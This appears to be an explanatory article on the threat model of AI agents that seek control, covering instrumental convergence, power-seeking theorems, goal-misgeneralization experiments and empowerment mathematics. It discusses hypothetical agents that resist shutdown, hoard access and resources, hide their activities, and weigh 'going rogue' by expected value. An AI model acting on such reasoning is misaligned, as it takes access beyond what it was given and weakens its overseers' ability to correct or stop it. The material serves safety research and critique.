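# AI agents that maximise control for its own sake

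## What it means for an AI to maximise control

A control-maximising agent is an AI agent that acts to increase its own capacity to sense and affect the world, and has no other goal. It is usually contrasted with a machine that makes paperclips, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses in *The Superintelligent Will* as an example of how simple a very capable AI's purpose could be. The machine's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that will ever exist within its reach. It might gather steel, money, factories and computers on an enormous scale, but only to make paperclips, and a factory that could not add to the total would be worthless to it. A control-maximising agent has no further purpose for the camera feeds, passwords, accounts and obedient machines it gathers, and no amount of them would be enough.

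This is a threat model, a description of something that could go wrong, which researchers use to decide what to look for and guard against. Nobody has established that any current AI system is an agent of this kind. Here, an agent "wants" something if it selects its actions by how well they bring that thing about, and the word implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, as people do when they say that their car did not want to start.

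### Goals, sensors and actuators

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake (some authors, including Bostrom, call it a "final goal"). An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Money is a common example. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) imagine an AI whose goal is to prove theorems and which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. The same goal can be terminal for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to go on living for its own sake. An AI might not want this, but it would still have a reason to keep operating if its goal lay in the future and its own work would help achieve it.

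Most of the literature treats control as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will share many instrumental ones, including control. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*, a glossary entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines power-seeking as an attempt to gain more general ability to control one's environment, but doesn't specify what the ability is for. The control-maximising agent is a more unusual case because it seeks control as an end in itself.

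According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal, so intelligence alone would not stop an agent from wanting access for its own sake. Bales and colleagues report an objection by Müller and Cannon, who hold that general intelligence in the full sense includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, and that an agent with this ability might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply in their review that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems right as far as it goes, but it concerns people, who do not start out with a single goal.

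The other half of the definition concerns what an agent can sense and affect. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, describes an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot has cameras and motors, while a software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets. For an AI agent working inside a company's computer network, a log feed is a sensor, permission to change other people's accounts is an actuator, and a password can be both.

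*Agents and Environments*, a section of another textbook, distinguishes the command an agent issues from the action that follows. In its example, a household program that buys toilet paper may issue a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 and get nothing, because the shop has run out or the price has changed. An agent can therefore gain control by adding an actuator, such as a new account, but also by making an existing command more reliable or adding a sensor that shows it whether the command worked.

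### Policy, reward and horizon

A policy is an agent's rule for acting. It assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores a single step. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the reward as R(s, a, s′), a function of the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. They score a whole policy by its expected return:

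V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in most of the simulated experiments on this subject, a training process adjusts the policy to raise V. The training process uses the reward, but the finished agent may not have taken it as its own goal, and much of the subject depends on whether it has.

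An agent's horizon is how many steps ahead it counts the consequences of its actions. A designer may fix the horizon, as *Intelligent Agents* does for an imaginary vacuum cleaner that earns a point for every clean square at every step of a 1,000-step lifetime. A designer may instead use a discount factor, γ, which makes rewards count for gradually less the further away they are. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one per cent of the same reward now; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 60 per cent. An agent with the lower factor therefore has little reason to keep access that might be useful some day, while one with the higher factor may have a good deal.

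### Three ways an AI could come to behave like this

An AI can gain control without seeking it if people hand it over. Bales and colleagues, for example, mention that militaries might give AI systems control of drones. That is a separate problem from the one discussed here, which concerns agents that accumulate control themselves. Such agents might arise in three ways.

Someone might make control an AI system's objective, either deliberately or by mistake. In a footnote, Bales and colleagues observe that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, and that the danger would then not depend on instrumental convergence. The motive could be innocent. Researchers, for example, have given simulated agents objectives of this type, usually empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its later sensor readings. As an example of a mistaken objective,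 Bales and colleagues describe a system for a boat-racing game that was rewarded for in-game points and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. A company that scored a network-monitoring agent by the number of machines it could see and administer would be making the same type of error, because it would be rewarding the agent for gaining control instead of for monitoring the network well.

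Control could also start as a means and become an end during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a small example, in which an agent was trained in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detour lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which were displayed on the screen. The researchers think one likely reason the agent learned the wrong goal is that keys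 gave it more frequent feedback than chests did.

Short training episodes can have a similar effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent collects apples in a world with monsters and can pick up shields, each of which cancels out one monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this, because the agent then experienced periods without monsters. Keys and shields are crude stand-ins for accounts and permissions, but they show the mechanism at issue, in which an agent keeps pursuing something that was useful throughout its training after it stops being useful. Some researchers call this intrinsic power-seeking when the agent is pursuing power.

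The remaining possibility is that the agent has an open-ended terminal goal, such as making paperclips, and is still gathering the means to pursue it. Suppose that at each step a machine can either make one paperclip or build one copy of itself. An agent that starts with one machine and has a horizon of ten steps can make the most paperclips, 512, by building machines for the first eight steps and paperclips for the last two. With a horizon of 100 steps, it would build machines for the first 98, so at step 90 it would have a vast number of machines and no paperclips. The example is artificial because nothing in it ever runs out, but it shows how an agent with a definite purpose could seem to be gathering means for their own sake.

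### Why the difference matters

An agent's behaviour is often consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues found a small example in another game, CoinRun, where the coin had always been at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could have learned either to move right or to go to the wall. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases, which favoured "move right".

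A comparable test for control would be to offer the agent a trade. An agent that wants paperclips should give up its access to a system if the trade yields more paperclips overall. An agent that wants access for its own sake should agree only if the trade brings it more access elsewhere. An agent acting from a habit left over from training might accept or refuse, depending on how closely the offer resembled situations it had trained on. A capable agent might also recognise the offer as a test, so a single response would be weak evidence of its motive. The categories are not always distinct. An agent that keeps spare computing capacity with no use in mind may be acting from habit or taking a sensible precaution against surprises.

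The distinction affects how we can predict an agent's behaviour. Bostrom's methods for predicting a very intelligent agent include trusting that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, and asking which instrumental goals would serve almost any terminal goal. The first would help with an objective that somebody wrote in, and the second with the paperclip maker. Neither is much help with an agent like the key collector, which kept collecting keys even where doing so brought no reward. To predict that agent, we need to know what its training was like.

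The remedies also differ. If control is the written objective, the designers can write a different one. If the agent is building up its means in order to make paperclips, it already has a terminal goal, so giving it one would not help. The designers would have to change how much the goal demands, or over what horizon. If a means has become an end, the intervention belongs in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the keys-and-chests game and varied the share of training levels in which hoarding keys was a mistake. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent kept the wrong goal until hoarding was a mistake in about one level in ten.

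They also tried training methods that seek out levels with high regret, meaning the gap between the agent's reward and the reward the best possible policy would have received. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that expose it, so these methods train it on more of them. The methods helped in most tests, but in the keys-and-chests game the most flexible one did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from experience. The approach also assumes that the trainers can create the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. That is fairly easy with keys in a maze but would be much harder with administrator access to real systems.

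### What the evidence has to settle

How seriously to take the threat model depends on whether control is useful for most goals, whether an agent could want control for its own sake, and whether having a terminal goal would stop the agent from accumulating it. These questions can have different answers. Control might be useful for nearly every goal even if no agent ever came to value it for its own sake, and an accident of training might produce an agent that hoards access even where access is useless.

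Philosophical arguments can show that a danger is plausible and which assumptions it depends on. Bales and colleagues advise reading them this way rather than as proofs, and they find little consensus about how likely the danger is. A small group of pessimists expects human extinction by default. Carlsmith has put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent, and Thorstad questions whether the risk is even that high.

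Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power over it. An optimal policy is one that no other policy could beat, and the result describes a statistical tendency among such policies. This is narrower than a claim about trained neural networks, which are rarely optimal and whose goals come from their particular histories. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concedes that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to the general claim, but it defends the core idea and argues that the idea predicts more about agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

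Experimenters choose a simulated agent's objective or training history, so their experiments can show what it produces. The simulated worlds are tiny, and even there the agent's goal can remain uncertain. Langosco and colleagues claim only to have found a plausible wrong goal for each of their agents, and allow that others might fit. Tests of language models come closer to the systems people use. A researcher stages a situation where a model could take more access than its task requires and records how often it does so, but the result may depend heavily on how the researcher words the situation. Incidents with real AI agents can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, with real permissions and sometimes real damage, but they are weaker evidence of why it occurs. When an agent takes access nobody gave it, the access may be its goal or a means to another goal, and the record of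 a single episode will often fit both.

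## The argument that most goals make control worth having

The usual argument for expecting AI agents to seek control starts with an agent that has some other goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarised the part of the argument about self-protection. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off.

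The same reasoning applies to resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Such a system might also copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing any one would matter less.

Bostrom generalised examples like these into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He argued that each would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue it.

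An agent whose goal depends on how the future goes is more likely to achieve it if it stays in operation, knows more and can do more. The same would be true for most other goals it might have had. If the agent can roughly predict the effects of its actions and chooses actions by their consequences, it will therefore tend to seek all three, and we can expect this without knowing what its goal is.

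Control in the sense of sensors and actuators covers much of Bostrom's list. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains the sensor half in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Suppose an agent can act now or look at some new data first. If it looks, it can still ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway, so looking never takes a strategy away from it. In 1966, I. J. Good proved the closely related theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. A log feed isn't free in this sense if it takes an hour to read or alerts the security team when someone opens it.

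If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence, makes a much stronger version of the argument. It compares instrumental goals to refuelling, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them need to stop for fuel. It argues that a superintelligence would try to survive, hide its activities, prevent rival AIs and take as many resources as it could reach. It would also prefer plans in which other agents make few decisions that matter. The supplement says these things are useful for almost any goal, with an exception for an AI that cared deeply about people. The refuelling comparison is less helpful in explaining why an AI would take as much as it could, because drivers stop when the tank is full.

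### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to this step. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the delivery.

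Some people reply that a superintelligence would acquire resources because doing so would cost it so little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about costs such as harm to people, which count only if the agent cares about them. He is less convincing about time and energy, because a capable agent would need less of both to acquire resources, regardless of what it wanted.

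How much control an agent would pursue also matters. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He argues that supporting a prediction of catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks the leading arguments establish something much weaker.

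Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a difficulty with the first half of the claim. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that it means raising the probability of success, which fits a goal like proving a theorem better than one that can be achieved to different degrees, like making paperclips.

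### Carlsmith's conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) relied on the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. He wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and he used this idea to support two premises of a longer argument for catastrophic risk. One is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The other is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, and he sets out the conditions that an agent's agency, motivation and incentives must meet before the argument applies to it.

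The agent's behaviour has to come from planning, and Carlsmith notes that a language model may do some planning without its plans driving what it does. The agent also has to be coherent enough to carry out a plan it chose earlier, and to know enough about the world to be able to notice a route to power. Even then, its search for plans may never find that route.

The argument applies only if the agent cares at least a little about the results of its actions, over a long enough period. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are short enough that gaining control on a large scale would not be worthwhile. It could be worthwhile for a longer task, such as helping a company grow over five years. He also warns that an AI could end up with long-term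 goals by accident, for example if it came to understand "harmlessness" as including harm in the distant future.

The size of the goal matters as well as its duration. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that large-scale influence is useful only for large-scale goals. An agent whose goal is to tidy one database can use administrator rights over that database, but control of the whole company's network would hardly improve the result.

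Carlsmith thinks incentives were the least developed part of earlier discussions. He compares the AI's position to that of an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is without the money, how much she wants it, how strongly she objects to stealing, how much she fears the consequences of failing, and how likely she is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent values success at 10, failure at −20 and its best honest alternative at 4, and that the steps involved in going rogue subtract 1. With probability p of success, going rogue is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) − 1, which exceeds 4 only if p is above five sixths. If failure were worth 0 instead, p would only need to be above one half. If the honest alternative were worth 9.5, the agent would stay honest even if it were certain to succeed.

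Carlsmith uses the framework to explain why earlier writers reached the conclusion so easily. They often assumed a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent need not worry about failing, and if it objects to one route, it can probably find another it doesn't object to. It then needs only to see some advantage in having taken over. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a single AI could reach this position if capabilities rose very fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because many other AIs would exist by then and people could use some of them to guard against it.

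### POWER in a small example

Other researchers have tried to replace "a wide range of goals" with something they can count. Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They measure how well placed an agent is in a given state by asking how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They call this quantity POWER. In the version that Thorstad presents, it is

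POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the return from the best policy starting in state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent's choices can't affect the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a discounted total into something like a reward per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on which goals we average over and how likely we take each to be.

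Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go on to end state B or C. The agent stays in whichever end state it reaches, and only end states carry reward. We draw the rewards for A, B and C independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, so each set of three rewards represents one possible goal.

Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three are behind the right door, so the right door is the best choice for two thirds of goals. Behind the left door the agent can expect a reward of 1/2, the average of a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Behind the right door it takes the better of B and C. The chance that both rewards fall below some value x is x², so the better one has density 2x, and its average is

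∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

The right-hand room therefore has a POWER of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the left-hand room. If the right door led to n end states instead of two, the share of goals favouring that door and the POWER behind it would both equal n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine end states.

The agent in this example knows its own goal and places no value on having a choice. If it goes right, it does so because it wants B or C, and it will give up the other as soon as it arrives. The two-thirds figure describes what we should expect when we know the layout of the doors but not the agent's goal. An agent that ranks A highest has no reason to open the right door, however many rooms lie behind it.

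### Why symmetry is enough

The two-thirds figure doesn't depend on drawing the rewards uniformly. If any three different numbers are assigned to A, B and C in each of the six possible orders, the largest is behind the right door in four of them. A second argument extends to larger environments. Whenever the left door is best, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a goal for which the right door is best, and no two left-door goals turn into the same right-door goal. So there are at least as many right-door goals as left-door goals.

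Turner and colleagues proved a general version. They describe an agent's options by how often, with discounting, it would visit each state under each policy. Suppose one action leads to a larger region of states and another to a smaller one, and that after some relabelling of states, the agent could do everything in the larger region that it could do in the smaller one. If the agent can't enter either region by another route, entering the larger region is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as entering the smaller one. This holds for every discount factor below 1.

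The result matters for safety because designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent never leaves. Almost any other part of the environment contains a copy of a single state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad objects that they offer little support for this last step. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and POWER is just the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save whales would also seek it. Their theorem can even be read as reassuring, since an agent that keeps its options open has a reason to avoid irreversible changes. But the agent would be protecting its own options, and it might do so by removing people who could restrict them.

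Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how a designer lays out the environment's states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other region, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour well, designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as it treats shutdown, but in that case counting states alone is a poor way to predict behaviour.

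A defender can reply that most goals people would give an AI concern the outside world, and that Dreamland and shutdown are about equally useless for those goals. That seems right to me about such goals, but the reply is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Another problem with the counting argument is that it concerns goals the agent might have had, while an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad gives the example of an old lady crossing the street, whom he values helping and would hate to rob. Swapping those two values describes a possible person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person, however many other crimes he could commit. Likewise, he argues, an AI that learned its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment may prefer shutdown to harming people without that being a matter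 of luck.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly answers this, because it counts the settings of the process that produces the agent's decisions rather than the agent's goals. A process is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli show that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of decision-makers, including ones that are far from optimal. They apply the result to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

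The hallway example shows why the argument doesn't require an optimal agent. Suppose a training process aims the agent at whichever end state the designer marks, but the agent reaches that state only 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. If the designer marks A, the agent goes through the right door 40 per cent of the time. If the designer marks B or C, it does so 80 per cent of the time. The right door is therefore still the more likely choice in two of the three settings. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) adds that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake, and that useful training processes are often retargetable. A company, for example, wants to be able to train the same kind of system for many different jobs.

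*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) builds on the same model and brings the theory closer to real training. Thorstad expects his criticisms of the original theorem to apply to many of its extensions, and they do seem to apply here in part. A share of possible settings is a probability only if we know how developers choose among them, and developers try hard to avoid settings that produce dangerous systems. We can't learn how often they would fail by counting settings, because that depends on training.

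Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that systems with a good grasp of morality and instructions are much less likely to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his thesis, where he argued that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it if it optimises something else. A model's description of what it would do is also fairly weak evidence of what it would do with real access.

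### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

The theorems so far concern options, with little about taking things. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions. In each region, some of the agent's actions need resources and some produce them, and the agent can spend resources from one region in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. They ask what the agent does in a region whose state it doesn't care about. People who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone assume that it would do nothing there.

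The answer depends on what the researchers call a "cheap lunch". This is a series of actions that may need some resources to start but eventually recovers them, such as building solar panels that later generate the energy used to make them. If such a series is available in the region, and it yields resources that would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

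The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Suppose the best outcome it can achieve elsewhere is worth 10 without the region's resources and 15 with them. If the best and worst states of the region differ in value to the agent by only 3, it will take the resources, because the gain of 5 outweighs anything it could lose there. If they differ by 7, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will. This comparison quantifies Thorstad's objection that agents have several goals. Caring about people protects them only if the agent cares enough compared with what it could gain.

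Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or a disordered X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If a region has no weight, and the other regions contain enough 0s to convert, the agent burns every cell in the region or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone who lived there and cared about the original pattern would lose it.

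Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer several writers who expect powerful AIs to be peaceful. Hall and Waser argued that such systems would behave ethically because they would benefit from trade and cooperation. In the model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere would matter only if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded, and they estimate that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

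Much of this conclusion depends on assuming that the agent can take resources without losing much in the long run. That might be true of an administrator account that nobody monitors, but stealing one from a well-guarded network risks detection and shutdown, which could be a lasting loss. The researchers also acknowledge that their agent is effectively almost omniscient, that it stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model handles rival agents only crudely. They conclude that designers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that include the right concern for the places where people live.

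### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney's results are more general because he makes no assumption about regions or about rewards that add up over time. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He considers an agent whose preferences are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. The agent must care about something, but its preferences can otherwise be anything.

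If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might come close to this, since they help with nearly anything. He also answers Gallow's complaint that such results are close to true by definition. They yield a prediction about behaviour, which is that an agent will give something up, or run some risk, to move from a position with the smaller set to one whose set extends beyond it in every direction.

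Few real choices are this simple, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore asks whether a broader measure could rank every pair of positions by power and still predict which one a random agent would probably choose, and he proves that none can.

His proof works for three or more outcomes, but the arithmetic is easy with four. One position lets the agent block any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome it hates and three it likes equally, does better by blocking, because this rules out the bad outcome, while promoting a good one would leave a one-in-six chance of the bad one. An agent that is hard to please and wants only one outcome does better by promoting it,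 because that gives it a one-half chance instead of one third. Which position a randomly chosen agent is more likely to prefer depends on whether easily pleased agents are more common, and the concept of power does not determine whether they are.

An AI agent could have to choose between permission to veto changes to a company's software and permission to push changes through, which are both forms of control. Its preference would depend on whether it is mainly trying to prevent something or to achieve something, so someone who didn't know its goal could not predict its choice.

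The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can both block and promote, so no goal gives it a reason to prefer a different position. Nobody is likely to have such power, but he shows that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Most agents would want it unless they could already expect something very good without it, or getting it would require a very large sacrifice. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. The argument therefore works best for an agent that is already close to winning. Carlsmith's account reaches the same conclusion by a different route.

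Seeking power also need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact circumstances for later work.

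### How strong the tendency is

Gallow sets a very low standard for convergence and still finds less of it than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and he counts an act as convergent if she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. With ten options, an act with an 11 per cent chance would qualify. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires and choosing acts that give her more choices later. The hallway is an example of the last bias. Gallow insists that having more choices later differs from having power in any ordinary sense, although the two may coincide in a particular decision.

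Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. His conclusion depends partly on his assumption that knowing how much an agent values some possible worlds tells us nothing about how much it values others. Real goals probably have more structure. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Such structure could make general-purpose resources useful more often than they are for agents with Gallow's random desires, but how much more often would depend on the structure.

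A weak tendency could still be dangerous. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He adds that it would be more useful to know the chance that the agent seeks power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. Calculating that chance would require a well-founded account of how AI agents get their goals, which none of the theorems provides.

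Despite the objections, the argument still supports a tendency across goals. If we don't know what an agent wants, we should expect it to favour positions from which it could achieve more things, especially when control is easy to get or when it has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. This tendency comes from comparing many agents that want control for the sake of something else. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions in passing that an AI might also want to become larger or smarter as an end in itself, but its argument doesn't depend on this. If an agent's only goal is control, we have no range of goals to average over, and the benefit of more control no longer depends on what else the agent could do with it. The agent's behaviour depends on exactly what it counts as control and how far ahead it looks.

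## The mathematics of control as an objective

An agent that wants control for its own sake needs a way to compare how much control different situations give it. The standard measure is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) they describe it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry through the world to its own sensors. Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't average over possible goals, so it suits an agent that has no goal beyond control. Its definition uses mutual information and channel capacity, two ideas from information theory.

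### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three, because 2³ = 8. In general, if X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when we know the outcome in advance. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

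Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later sensor reading S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains, on average, once we know the action. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, each half the time, and a lamp then shines red for one button and green for the other. With perfect wiring, knowing the button removes all uncertainty about the lamp, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the colour is random, it is zero.

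The result also depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always presses the red button will always see a red lamp if the wiring is perfect. There is then no uncertainty to remove, so the mutual information is zero, although the wiring is as good as before. Channel capacity gets round this by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the buttons could produce:

C = max I(A; S), over all action distributions p(a)

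The capacity is 1 bit for the perfect lamp and 0.53 bits for the faulty one, whatever the agent actually does with the buttons.

### From capacity to empowerment

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, it is

Empₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ)

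where S′ is the sensor reading after the last action. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that is left. An agent that sits still all day has the same empowerment as a restless one with the same body in the same position.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add that an agent seeking empowerment calculates how it could affect the world from various positions and uses the results to decide where to go. It doesn't act out the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum. They also require that the agent's actions cause its sensor readings. An agent that always starts work at dusk will be active as the temperature falls, but it doesn't control the temperature.

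Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that empowerment combines the variety of outcomes with the agent's ability to control them. A roulette wheel has many possible outcomes, but a spectator gains no empowerment from it because they can't influence it. Someone whose actions all reliably produce the same result has no empowerment either.

### A grid with five moves

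If nothing happens by chance, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the result, so H(S′ | A) is zero. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of different sensor readings the agent could bring about.

In a simple example, an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. In open space it can reach five cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it in place, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Two steps in open space allow 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so the agent can reach only 13 cells and its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

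If the sensor reports only the agent's row, the agent's one-step empowerment in open space falls from 2.32 to 1.58 bits. The agent can still move east and west, but those moves produce the same sensor reading as staying put.

| Position and sensor | Steps | Readings it can bring about | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, full position | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Corner, full position | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
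| Open space, full position | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner, full position | 2 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Open space, row only | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
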